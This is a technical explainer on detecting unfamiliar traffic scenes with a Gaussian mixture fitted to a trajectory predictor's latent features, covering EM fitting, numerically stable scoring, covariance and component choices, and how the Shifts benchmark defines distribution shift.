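# Detecting unfamiliar traffic situations with a Gaussian mixture over the features of a trajectory predictor

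## What the detector is meant to notice

An automated vehicle plans its motion around a forecast of where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Engineers call this task trajectory prediction and mostly use neural networks trained on recorded traffic for it. These networks can fail when the traffic around the vehicle is unlike the recordings, and the forecast may not show that anything is wrong. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022) point out in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction* that deep networks are often overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

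The latent Gaussian mixture detector is one attempt to provide a separate warning. It fits a probability density to the numbers that the network computes internally on its training data, and gives a high score to new situations whose numbers are improbable under that density. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and two German universities proposed it for trajectory prediction in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023).

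### From a traffic scene to a forecast

Suppose an automated vehicle is driving along a main road, and a van with its indicators off is approaching a T-junction from a side road on the right. In right-hand traffic, the van will enter the vehicle's lane if it turns right and cross that lane if it turns left.

The predictor receives the last five seconds of motion for the van and everyone near it. The data that Wiederer and colleagues used records positions and velocities five times a second. The predictor also gets a map with lane centre lines, speed limits and right of way. It outputs a handful of possible paths for the next five seconds, each with a probability. For the van, these might be a left turn at 45%, a right turn at 35%, and three versions of waiting at the line totalling 20%.

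A second program, the planner, uses these paths to choose the vehicle's own speed and course. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), which released the data, explains that the planner needs a forecast because a vehicle takes time to change its speed, and sudden changes can be dangerous for the people inside. The planner will have to brake hard if it reacts only once the van has pulled out, or if its forecast gave pulling out almost no probability.

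Most current predictors have two parts. The scene encoder turns the recent motion and the map into one vector per road user, and the decoder turns those vectors into paths and probabilities. In the predictor of Wiederer and colleagues, each vector contains 128 numbers, called latent features, which summarise everything within 50 metres of the road user. Nobody chose what each number stands for, but vans creeping up to junctions should ideally end up close together in this space and far from cars at motorway speed. The detector uses only the latent features, not the finished forecast.

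Once the five seconds have passed, we can measure the forecast's error. If it put a car 1, 2 and 6 metres too far along the road at three successive moments, the average displacement error (ADE) is 3 metres and the final displacement error (FDE) is 6. When there are several predicted paths, the weighted ADE (wADE) averages their ADEs in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the van turned right, and the right-turn path was off by half a metre on average, the left-turn path by 10 metres and the waiting paths by 6. The wADE is then 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.20 × 6, or nearly 5.9 metres.

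Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same conditions as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from conditions that the training data did not cover. Researchers choose where to draw the line. Malinin and colleagues drew it by place and weather. Their training data come from Moscow without rain or snow, so another dry day in Moscow is ID and a snowy day in Ann Arbor, Michigan, is OOD. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) give a longer list of shifts in *Forecasting the Past*: new weather, unseen road layouts, vehicles in unexpected places, erratic movements and traffic violations.

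An OOD score should be higher for OOD scenes than for ID ones. How well it separates them is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD scene scores higher than a randomly chosen ID scene. If two OOD scenes score 7 and 3 and two ID scenes score 4 and 2, the OOD scene scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 100%, and random scores give 50% on average. The calculation does not use the accuracy of the forecasts for those scenes.

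### New, wrong and open

That last point matters because people easily confuse three questions about the van: whether the scene is unlike anything in the training data, whether the forecast will be wrong, and whether anyone could have known from the sensor data which way the van would go.

The third question is how open the future is. Malinin and colleagues give the example of a driver who fails to indicate at a T-junction. The driver's intention is missing from the observations, and more hours of recording would not add it. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when a fleet starts work in a new city, and more data would reduce it. When the future is open, the error can be large even if the predictor is not at fault. In the example above, the predictor listed the right turn with a fair probability, and the wADE was still almost 6 metres.

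Novelty and error come apart too, and real traffic supplies cases of every combination.

The detector is meant to notice unfamiliar scenes that the trajectory predictor may forecast wrongly. In one such scene, a Waymo robotaxi hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Waymo (2024) traced both collisions to the persistent mismatch in orientation between the two trucks, which led its software to mispredict where the pickup would go. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, the recall notice on file with the American road-safety regulator, describes a rare configuration in which the pickup's rearmost wheels had a large steering angle and the pickup never settled in behind the tow truck.

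A predictor can also forecast well in a scene that the benchmark labels as new. *Introducing the Shifts Challenge*, by OATML, the Oxford group that helped run a competition on the Shifts data, gives the example of a predictor trained in Moscow and then used in Tel Aviv. Many streets in Tel Aviv will look much like streets in Moscow, and the predictor may do well on them. Flagging such a street improves a detector's AUROC, though a passenger would call it a false alarm.

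Forecasts can also be wrong in familiar scenes. OATML's example is very dense traffic in Moscow, which counts as ID because of the city but may be so scarce in the training set that errors are large. A plainer case occurred on 8 April 2025, when an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a car that had approached from the side. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the software predicted the car would proceed, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the car stopped to let it pass. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph. Outsiders cannot check what Zoox's training data contained, but it is very common for a car to edge up to a road and stop. Such a car could plausibly go or wait, and the software seems to have put too much weight on one of those outcomes. There is no obvious reason why a measure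 of novelty would have caught that error.

Some accidents are harder to classify as familiar or unfamiliar. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* describes a robotaxi that hit the back of a city bus at about 10 mph after the bus had pulled out from its stop and halted. Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". But the bus was articulated, and the robotaxi had lost sight of the front section while its forecast still treated the two sections as linked. The scene is familiar if described as a bus leaving a stop, but much less so if the description includes the bend in the bus and its hidden front section. The detector's description is whatever the encoder has kept in its 128 numbers.

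In the remaining combination, the situation is familiar and the prediction is right, as when a car holds its lane at a steady speed on a dry Moscow road. Most driving is like this, and the detector should give it a low score nearly every time.

Prediction errors are larger on average in new scenes. For the predictor of Wiederer and colleagues, the wADE was 1.03 metres on the ID part of the Shifts test set and 1.23 metres on the OOD part. The increase is only about a fifth, so scenes in new cities can still be easy to predict and scenes in familiar cities hard. Malinin and colleagues found a sharper difference between detecting unfamiliar data and detecting inaccurate forecasts in another part of their dataset, where ensembles of ten models forecast air temperature. The best measure of disagreement among the models distinguished shifted weather data from familiar data with an AUROC of 79.9%,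 against 66.0% for a measure of total uncertainty, but the measure of total uncertainty was slightly better at identifying inaccurate forecasts.

Some researchers conclude that a monitor should aim to catch the model's errors rather than novelty. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should be judged by how many incorrect predictions it discards, and that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. They call their alternative out-of-model-scope detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

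Wiederer and colleagues accept that one signal will not detect both unfamiliar situations and prediction errors. Alongside the Gaussian mixture, they train a small network, the error regression, to estimate the predictor's displacement error from the same latent features. They show two familiar scenes in which the predictor missed a lane change and a right turn, and the error regression correctly gave a high value in both. They argue for keeping a novelty score as well, because a situation unlike the training data calls for care even when the estimated error is low. This seems reasonable, since the error estimate comes from a network trained on familiar scenes. It is a reason to want a second signal, but whether the likelihood of the latent features is a good one is an empirical question.

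### Learning from familiar traffic alone

The obvious detector, a classifier trained to tell ID scenes from OOD scenes, is hard to build because OOD scenes are rare. Itkina and Kochenderfer argue that nobody can put together a proper training set of them, because nobody can foresee everything that may happen on a road. A classifier whose OOD examples were snowy streets might learn to recognise snow but be no use for detecting a pickup on a tow hook.

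Wiederer and colleagues treat the task as a one-class problem. The detector is trained only on ID data. It models where those data lie in the latent feature space and gives a high score to any scene that falls where the training data were sparse. However, they chose the number of mixture components by the AUROC on a development set with OOD labels. They fitted the mixture without OOD scenes, but someone with no labelled OOD scenes could not choose the number of components this way.

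The detector is also post-hoc, meaning that it is added to a finished predictor without changing the predictor's weights or forecasts. This is useful to a company that has already tested its predictor at length, because a monitor that required retraining would change the predictor, and the company would have to repeat the tests.

The mixture's other advantage is that it adds little running time. Much of the earlier work used ensembles, in which several predictors forecast the same scene and their disagreement serves as the warning. Running five predictors one after another instead of just one adds 400% to the running time. The mixture reuses features that the encoder already computes. Wiederer and colleagues measured 0.05 milliseconds for the mixture and 0.09 milliseconds for the error regression, which together add about 5% to the predictor's running time.

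### Where the idea came from

The method started in image classification. A classifier assigns probabilities to a fixed list of classes, and it can give one class a very high probability even when the picture belongs to none of them. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used the internal features of trained classifiers instead of these probabilities. They fitted one multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped density in many dimensions, to the features of each class. Each class had its own mean, but all shared one covariance matrix, which describes how far the features spread in each direction. The score for a new picture was its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean, a distance that accounts for this spread.

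For a network trained to classify small photographs of ten kinds of object, with pictures of house numbers as the OOD set, this score alone reached an AUROC of 93.9%. The classifier's top probability reached 89.9%, and ODIN, an existing method, reached 96.7%. Lee and colleagues reached 99.1% by adding a small perturbation to the input and combining features from several layers.

Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, doubted that all classes spread in the same way. They tried a separate covariance for each class, and Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of several Gaussians and can fit a curved or lumpy cloud of points. They labelled a picture out-of-distribution (OOD) if it had low likelihood under the fitted density. These more flexible densities scored up to 12 percentage points higher than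 a covariance shared by all classes, but not in every test. In one test with indoor and outdoor scenes as the OOD set, the mixture on an inner layer scored 75.3% and the shared covariance 84.3%.

Researchers gradually applied density estimation over learned features to driving data. The method in *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2021) trains a network to compress and reconstruct normal trajectories, then estimates the density of the compressed vectors. Itkina and Kochenderfer built a normalizing flow, a more flexible density model, into a trajectory predictor and trained the two together. In 2023, Wiederer and colleagues returned to the simpler approach used in image classification and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of a trained predictor.

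Moving from image classification to trajectory prediction changes the problem in two ways. First, the OOD cases lie much closer to the ID ones, because a street in Tel Aviv is still a street with cars on it, whereas a house number is a different kind of picture from a photograph of a frog. Second, a trajectory predictor has no list of classes. Lee and colleagues could fit a separate Gaussian to each class, such as frogs or ships, but here a single mixture has to cover the features of every road user in the training set, with no labels to show which of them belong together.

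## Building the detector step by step

Wiederer and colleagues first train the trajectory predictor, then freeze its weights and fit the mixture to the vectors that its scene encoder produces for the training data. Their code, published as joodu, has an option to skip training the predictor and load a saved one. They also released the predictor from their 2023 experiments, and De Vita and colleagues later built a different detector on it.

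### Training and freezing the predictor

The predictor is a modified HiVT (Hierarchical Vector Transformer, 2022), whose local encoder serves as the scene encoder. For each past moment, the encoder receives seven numbers about a road user: position, velocity and acceleration, each in two directions, and a flag that distinguishes vehicles from pedestrians. It also receives ten numbers about each short piece of lane centre line, including whether the traffic lights leave the lane open. All positions are relative, so moving a whole scene to another part of the map does not change its vectors.

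None of these inputs describes rain or snow, so bad weather can raise the detector's score only if it changes how people drive and walk.

The decoder passes information between all the road users in the scene, then outputs five possible paths with their probabilities. Each path is a sequence of two-dimensional Gaussians, one for each future time step. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the density that the five weighted paths together give to the path the road user actually took. The decoder's output is therefore also a Gaussian mixture, but it describes future positions in metres, while the detector's mixture describes latent features and shares no parameters with it.

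Training takes 64 passes through the data on four graphics cards, after which the weights stay fixed. If engineers retrain the predictor, they will have to fit the mixture again even if the forecasts have hardly changed, because the new encoder may put the same scene at a quite different point in the 128-dimensional space.

### Fitting the mixture

The second phase begins by running the frozen encoder over the 388,406 sequences of the training set and collecting the vectors. Wiederer and colleagues assume that the density of these vectors has the form

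$$q(\mathbf{h})=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\phi_c\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{h}\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_c,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is a vector of latent features and $C$ is the number of components, six in their case. Component $c$ has a weight $\phi_c$, a mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ and a covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each component is a multivariate Gaussian,

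$$\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{h}\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_c,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{D/2}\,|\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c|^{1/2}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}d_c^2\right),\qquad d_c^2=(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c^{-1}(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c),$$

with $D=128$. The quantity $d_c$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the component's mean.

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm fits the mixture without knowing at the start what the components are or which one each vector belongs to. Each is easy to estimate given the other, so EM alternates between estimating the vectors' labels from the current components and estimating each component's mean and covariance from the current labels.

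Fitting the mixture requires a starting point, which Wiederer and colleagues get from k-means clustering. K-means picks six centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The sizes, means and covariances of the groups can then serve as the first guess for the mixture.

In the expectation step, EM computes how much of each training vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ belongs to each component under the current guess:

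$$r_{ic}=\frac{\phi_c\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{h}_i\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_c,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\phi_k\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{h}_i\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_k,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_k)}.$$

These shares add up to 1 for each vector. A vector deep inside one component's cloud of points has a share close to 1 for that component, while a vector between two clouds may have equal shares for both components.

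In the maximisation step, EM recomputes the weights, means and covariances with the shares as weights. With $N$ training vectors and $N_c=\sum_i r_{ic}$,

$$\phi_c=\frac{N_c}{N},\qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_{ic}\,\mathbf{h}_i,\qquad \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_{ic}\,(\mathbf{h}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)(\mathbf{h}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)^{\top}.$$

A round of these two steps never lowers the likelihood of the training vectors. Wiederer and colleagues allow at most 100 rounds. The result may be a local optimum, so different starting clusters can lead to a different mixture. The usual precaution is to run the procedure several times from different starting clusters and keep the mixture with the highest likelihood.

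These settings match the defaults of scikit-learn's *GaussianMixture*, a standard Python implementation, which also starts from k-means and runs for at most 100 rounds. By default it uses only one initialization and stops early when a round improves the average log-likelihood by less than 0.001. Wiederer and colleagues do not name the library they used, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Computing the score

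For a new road user, the encoder produces a vector $\mathbf{h}$, and the OOD score is its negative log-likelihood:

$$s(\mathbf{h})=-\log q(\mathbf{h}).$$

A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, so the score can be negative. A single score means little without the scores of familiar traffic for comparison.

Computing the formulas directly would fail in 128 dimensions. If the variance in every direction were 0.001, the determinant $|\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c|$ would be $10^{-384}$, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The exponential also rounds to zero once $d_c^2$ exceeds about 1,500. If that happened for all six components, the density would be zero and the score infinite, so the detector could not distinguish a slightly odd scene from an extremely odd one.

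A Cholesky factorisation solves the problem with the determinant. It writes each covariance as $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c=\mathbf{L}_c\mathbf{L}_c^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{L}_c$ has zeros above its diagonal. The program then solves $\mathbf{L}_c\mathbf{z}_c=\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ row by row from the top. The squared length of $\mathbf{z}_c$ equals $d_c^2$, and the logarithm of the determinant is twice the sum of the logarithms of the diagonal entries of $\mathbf{L}_c$. The logarithm of a component's contribution to the density is then

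$$a_c=\log\phi_c-\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi-\sum_{j=1}^{D}\log L_{c,jj}-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mathbf{z}_c\rVert^2 .$$

To add up the contributions, the program has to leave the logarithmic scale briefly, and the log-sum-exp trick makes this safe. Let $m$ be the largest of the $a_c$. Then

$$s(\mathbf{h})=-m-\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}\exp(a_c-m).$$

The largest term in the sum is now $\exp(0)=1$, so the sum cannot be zero. Other terms may still round to zero, but only if they are too small to affect the sum noticeably.

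The factorisation does not depend on the new scene, so a program can do it once, after fitting. scikit-learn stores the Cholesky factors of the inverse covariances, which makes scoring faster. The mixture code in the Python library detectors also uses a Cholesky factorisation and a triangular solve.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose there are only two latent features and EM has produced two components. The round component has weight 0.7, mean (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. The flat component has weight 0.3, mean (4, 0), a horizontal variance of 1 and a vertical variance of 0.25.

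The point (0.5, 0.5) has a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from the round component, so that component's log contribution is log 0.7 − log 2π − 0.25, or −2.445. For the flat component, the difference from the mean is (−3.5, 0.5). The Cholesky factor has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal, so z = (−3.5, 1) and the squared distance is 13.25. The log contribution is log 0.3 − log 2π − log 0.5 − 6.625, or −8.974. Log-sum-exp combines the two into a log density of −2.44, which comes almost entirely from the round component. The score is the negative of this, 2.44.

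The point (2, 3) is far from both components. Its squared distance is 13 from the round component and 40 from the flat one, where z = (−2, 6). Its score is 8.69. Only about one in 665 points drawn from the round component would lie at least that far from its mean, so it would be reasonable to flag the point as unusual under this mixture.

| Point | Log contribution, round | Log contribution, flat | Score |
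|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −2.44 | −8.97 | 2.44 |
| (2, 0) | −4.19 | −4.35 | 3.58 |
| (6, 0) | −20.19 | −4.35 | 4.35 |
| (2, 3) | −8.69 | −22.35 | 8.69 |
| (4, 2) | −12.19 | −10.35 | 10.20 |

The points (6, 0) and (4, 2) are both 2 units from the mean of the flat component, but (6, 0) scores 4.35 and (4, 2) scores 10.20. The training data around that mean vary a good deal horizontally but very little vertically, so a vertical step of 2 units is much more unusual than a horizontal step of the same length.

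The point (2, 0) lies halfway between the means, and both components contribute about equally. If it were a training vector, the expectation step would assign 54% of it to the round component and 46% to the flat one. The maximisation step would then count it as 0.54 of a point when computing the round component's mean and 0.46 of a point for the flat one's.

### Size and running time

Wiederer and colleagues report that their mixture has 99,078 parameters. They do not mention what kind of covariance matrix they used, but one can work it out from this number. A full covariance matrix for 128 features has 128 × 128 entries, a mean has 128, and each component has one weight. Six components therefore need

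6 × (128 × 128 + 128) + 6 = 99,078

numbers, which matches exactly. Six diagonal matrices, with only a variance for each feature, would give 1,542 parameters, and one full matrix shared by all components would give 17,158.

About half of the 99,078 numbers are redundant. Each covariance matrix is symmetric, so only 8,256 of its 16,384 entries can vary freely, and the last weight follows from the other five, which leaves 50,309 free parameters. The training set is large enough to estimate them. If each sequence supplied one vector, a component would have about 65,000 vectors on average for its 8,384 free mean and covariance parameters.

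Wiederer and colleagues ran the mixture on an ordinary desktop processor, where it took 0.05 milliseconds, and the error regression on a graphics card. Together the two add 0.14 milliseconds, or about 5%, to the predictor's running time, so the predictor itself must take a little under 3 milliseconds. They do not report how many road users were included in these timings. But the triangular solves need only about 50,000 multiplications per road user, so even a crowded junction should not be a problem.

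Other density estimators can be much slower. Kernel density estimation puts a small bump of density on every training vector instead of summarising them all with six components, so the computation it needs grows with the size of the training set. De Vita and colleagues left it out of their driving simulator tests because it scaled too badly to run online.

### Which vectors to score

A mixture could be fitted to the output of any layer of the predictor. Wiederer and colleagues use the output of the local encoder, before the decoder exchanges information across the whole scene, and do not report trying other layers. The encoder has a 50-metre radius, so a lorry 80 metres away cannot affect a pedestrian's score, even if it affects the decoder's forecast.

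In image classification, the choice of layer can matter a great deal. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, fitted densities to four layers of a network trained on photographs of 100 kinds of object and used house numbers as the OOD set. The log-likelihood reached an AUROC of 81.1% on the layer nearest the output and 92.8% on the layer farthest from it. But for a network trained on ten kinds of object, those two layers did about equally well and a layer in between did worse, at 88.8%. These results don't give a rule for choosing a layer in a trajectory predictor, so it would be worth testing several.

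We must also decide whether a score should describe a single road user or the whole scene. The encoder outputs one vector per road user, and the detector scores each one, but the OOD labels in the Shifts data apply to whole scenes. Everyone on a snowy street is therefore labelled OOD, even a driver who behaves just as he would in summer.

A planner may need one score for the whole scene. Using the highest score accounts for the fact that one strange road user is enough to cause an accident, but it produces more false alarms in crowded scenes. If each familiar road user independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a scene with 20 of them would exceed it 18% of the time. The true figure may be lower because neighbours share much of the same surroundings, so their scores are not really independent. Averaging avoids this problem but can hide the one road user who matters among 19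 ordinary ones. Keeping the scores separate is probably best if the planner can use them, since it can then leave more room for a particular car.

### The shape of the covariances

Full covariance matrices require the most computation, but they let the detector identify unusual combinations of feature values. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Under a diagonal covariance, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same squared distance of 2. Under a full covariance, their squared distances are about 1.05 and 20. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the combination in the second vector almost never occurs in the training data. Strange traffic is often unusual in this way. For example, a speed of 50 km/h and a sharp turn are both normal, but they don't usually occur together.

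Sharing one covariance matrix among all components saves parameters but assumes that every cloud of points has the same shape. Ahuja and colleagues tested this assumption layer by layer for image classifiers. With one network and house numbers as the OOD set, the type of covariance made little difference on the last layer, where the AUROC was 77.2% with a shared matrix and 76.7% with mixtures. On the innermost layer they tested, the AUROC was 51.1% with the shared matrix, which is close to guessing, and 78.1% with mixtures. They explain that assuming a shared covariance has some justification at the output of a classifier, but none further inside. A scene encoder is an inner part of a network that has no classes, so separate full matrices are a sensible choice for it.

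Their drawback is that they can be nearly singular, meaning that the training vectors hardly vary in some directions. This always happens when there are fewer vectors than features, which is not a danger here unless a component shrinks to a handful of points. It can also happen with plenty of data if the features are redundant. Ndiour and colleagues found that the 512 features in the last layer of one image classifier filled only 85 dimensions, and that 29 were enough to keep 99.5% of the variance. Wiederer and colleagues do not report how many of their 128 dimensions the data fill.

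The standard remedy is to add a small number to the diagonal of each covariance matrix. scikit-learn adds 0.000001 by default. mlpack, a machine-learning library, can instead add a little random noise to the data. It also checks after every round of EM that the matrices are still valid.

The size of the added number affects the detector as well as the arithmetic. If the training vectors do not vary at all in some direction, scikit-learn's default gives the mixture a variance of 0.000001 there, and a new vector that is off by just 0.01 in that direction gets 50 added to its score. If the added number were 0.0001, the same deviation would add 0.5. The scores of ordinary vectors drawn from a single 128-dimensional Gaussian have a standard deviation of 8, so this setting, which many users never look at, can determine whether tiny deviations in such directions outweigh everything else. Wiederer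 and colleagues do not give their value in the paper, and anyone who wants to reproduce their scores would need it.

Before fitting the mixture, one can also remove directions in which the features vary little. Ahuja and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and keep enough of them to account for 99.5% of the total variance. In some cases this cut the number of dimensions by up to 90%.

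An unfamiliar vector may differ from the training data only in the directions that PCA discards. It would then land among the familiar vectors and get a low score. Ndiour and colleagues therefore compute a second score, the reconstruction error, which measures how much of the original vector PCA loses. Its results were erratic. For their network trained on ten kinds of object, again with house numbers as the OOD set, it reached 96.7% on the last layer but only 48.5% on the layer before.

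A good first check for a trajectory predictor is to compute the variance of the training vectors along each principal direction. This takes minutes and needs no OOD data. If a few dozen directions account for nearly all the variance, the choice between regularisation and PCA will matter a lot.

### Whether to normalise the features

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found a simple improvement for image classifiers. They divide every feature vector by its length, so that only its direction counts. Then they fit one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance, as Lee and colleagues did in 2018.

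It helps because feature vectors vary in length far more than the Gaussian model allows. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors have about the same length. In many trained classifiers, the lengths varied widely between and within classes, and the score depended mostly on length, so OOD images with short vectors were judged familiar.

Müller and Hein tested 44 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed and counted how many OOD images passed too. Normalisation reduced this share from 42.5% to 34.9% on average, and it helped in 41 of the 44 networks. In one network, on the OOD set they examined most closely, the share fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Two of the three exceptions were networks whose features were already close to Gaussian, and normalisation made their results slightly worse.

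It is doubtful whether the benefit of normalisation carries over to the latent Gaussian mixture detector. Part of the benefit came from making the classes similar enough to share one covariance matrix, and a mixture with six separate matrices does not need that similarity. The other part, reducing the extreme lengths within a class, could still help. But the length of a trajectory predictor's latent vector might carry useful information, for instance if fast or erratic movement makes it longer, and normalisation would discard that information. It would also force all vectors onto the surface of a sphere, where a tight cluster is almost flat, so the cluster's covariance becomes nearly singular in one more direction.

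Müller and Hein tested no trajectory predictors, and they note that nobody has yet made Gaussian mixtures work as post-hoc detectors at the scale of ImageNet. Their diagnosis is easier to apply to a trajectory predictor than their fix, which is to normalise the feature vectors. One can draw random vectors from the fitted mixture, compare their lengths with those of the real training vectors, and then check on familiar scenes whether the score rises with length. If the lengths match and the score does not depend on them, normalisation has little to correct.

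### Choosing the number of components

Wiederer and colleagues used OOD labels to choose only one setting, the number of components. They tried mixtures with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 components, and six gave the highest AUROC on the development set, where 9,569 of the 36,605 sequences are labelled OOD.

This choice probably did little to inflate the published result, because they selected one number from a list of only eight and measured the AUROC on a separate test set. With a development set of this size, chance alone would shift the AUROC of a useless detector by only about a third of a percentage point, assuming the sequences are independent. The bigger problem is that six may not be the right number for a different predictor or a different kind of shift. De Vita and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2023 detector, list the need for careful tuning as a weakness of one-class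 methods for trajectory data.

Familiar data alone is also enough to choose the number of components. The simplest way is to fit a mixture with each candidate number to most of the familiar drives, then choose the number that gives the highest average log-likelihood on the remaining drives. Each drive should be entirely in the fitting set or entirely in the held-out set, because two sequences recorded a few seconds apart are nearly identical.

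The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does not need held-out data. It is

$$\mathrm{BIC}=p\log N-2\log\hat{L},$$

where $p$ is the number of free parameters, $N$ the number of training vectors and $\hat{L}$ their likelihood under the fitted mixture. The lowest value wins, so extra components have to earn their place. Going from six components to eight adds 16,770 free parameters. With 388,406 vectors, the larger mixture wins if it raises the average log-likelihood by more than 0.28 per vector. That is a small gain in 128 dimensions, and BIC might well prefer a larger mixture than the one Wiederer and colleagues used.

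Ahuja et al. and Ndiour et al. both chose the number of components by BIC. In some of Ahuja et al.'s tests, the mixtures and the single Gaussians scored exactly the same, as they would if BIC had given one component per class. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020) fitted a single mixture with 1,000 components to the features of image classifiers, without using class labels. This mixture detected OOD images better than the class-based Mahalanobis score. Fitting 1,000 components with full covariance matrices would be hard on the Shifts data, since each component would have fewer than 400 vectors on average to estimate 8,256 covariance entries.

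Held-out likelihood and BIC both favor mixtures that describe familiar traffic well, but the mixture that does this best may not be the best at detecting unfamiliar traffic. A mixture with very many components might assign high density to regions of the feature space that contain only a few unusual training scenes. Wiederer and colleagues do not report how many components either method would have chosen, or how much that choice would have lowered AUROC.

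As a middle way, Ndiour and colleagues tuned their PCA settings on an auxiliary set of OOD images entirely different from those in the final test, and the settings still worked well there. For traffic, one could choose the number of components on snowy days in Moscow, for example, and then test the detector on dry days in Ann Arbor. This still requires some labelled OOD data, but it would show whether a number chosen for one kind of shift also works for another.

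## What the benchmarks count as a shift

The Shifts dataset labels scenes as in-distribution or out-of-distribution by city and weather, but other researchers hold out unusual road layouts, dangerous situations or particular manoeuvres. The same detector may do well under one definition of a shift and badly under another, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

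### Cities and weather in the Shifts data

Yandex, a Russian technology company, recorded the driving part of Shifts with its self-driving vehicles over eight months. Malinin and colleagues released 600,000 ten-second scenes from six places, with tags for place, season, time of day and weather. Their standard partition, which Wiederer and colleagues also used, sorts the scenes by place and weather:

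| Weather | Moscow | Skolkovo, Modiin, Innopolis | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | training, ID development, ID evaluation | shifted development | shifted evaluation |
| Rain | unused | shifted development | shifted evaluation |
| Sleet | unused | unused | shifted evaluation |
| Snow | unused | shifted development | shifted evaluation |

The training set has 388,406 scenes. The development set has 27,036 ID scenes and 9,569 shifted ones. The evaluation set has 26,865 ID scenes and 9,939 shifted ones, so 27% of its scenes are shifted. De Vita and colleagues list time of day among the shifts in this dataset, but the partition does not depend on it.

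Malinin and colleagues list 6,617 evaluation scenes from Ann Arbor and 3,322 from Tel Aviv, which add up to exactly 9,939. These counts contradict Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, the web page for the competition on these data, which puts Tel Aviv in the development set and Innopolis in the evaluation set.

Every OOD scene in this partition comes from a place that is missing from the training set, so the weather never changes without the place changing too. Malinin and colleagues drew the evaluation set from 50,000 scenes, of which 5,726 have rain, sleet or snow. Moscow accounts for 3,669 of these, which leaves 2,057 for the other five places. At most 21% of the 9,939 OOD scenes can therefore have rain, sleet or snow.

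If each scene counted once, a detector that recognised wet weather perfectly and scored everything else at random would have an AUROC of at most 0.21 × 100% + 0.79 × 50%, or about 60%. To do better, it would have to distinguish dry streets in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor from dry streets in Moscow.

The dataset also contains about 69,000 wet scenes from Moscow, and Malinin and colleagues provide software for making other partitions. One could use these scenes to measure how a detector responds to weather alone.

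The development set, on which Wiederer and colleagues tuned their mixture, covers different cities from the evaluation set. The evaluation cities also seem harder. For one baseline predictor of Malinin and colleagues, a recurrent network that imitates recorded driving, wADE was 14% higher on shifted scenes than on ID scenes in the development set and 27% higher in the evaluation set. Part of the reason may be that Skolkovo, which supplies nearly a quarter of the shifted development scenes, lies on the edge of Moscow.

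None of these shares measures how often a vehicle meets unfamiliar traffic. Malinin and colleagues picked the scenes from a much larger collection, favouring places where the fleet seldom drove and scenes where its predictor had made mistakes. The ID scenes are therefore probably harder than ordinary driving in Moscow. Some of them will be unusual, which could make detection more difficult. However, the training set has the same bias, so the mixture will have learnt from similar scenes.

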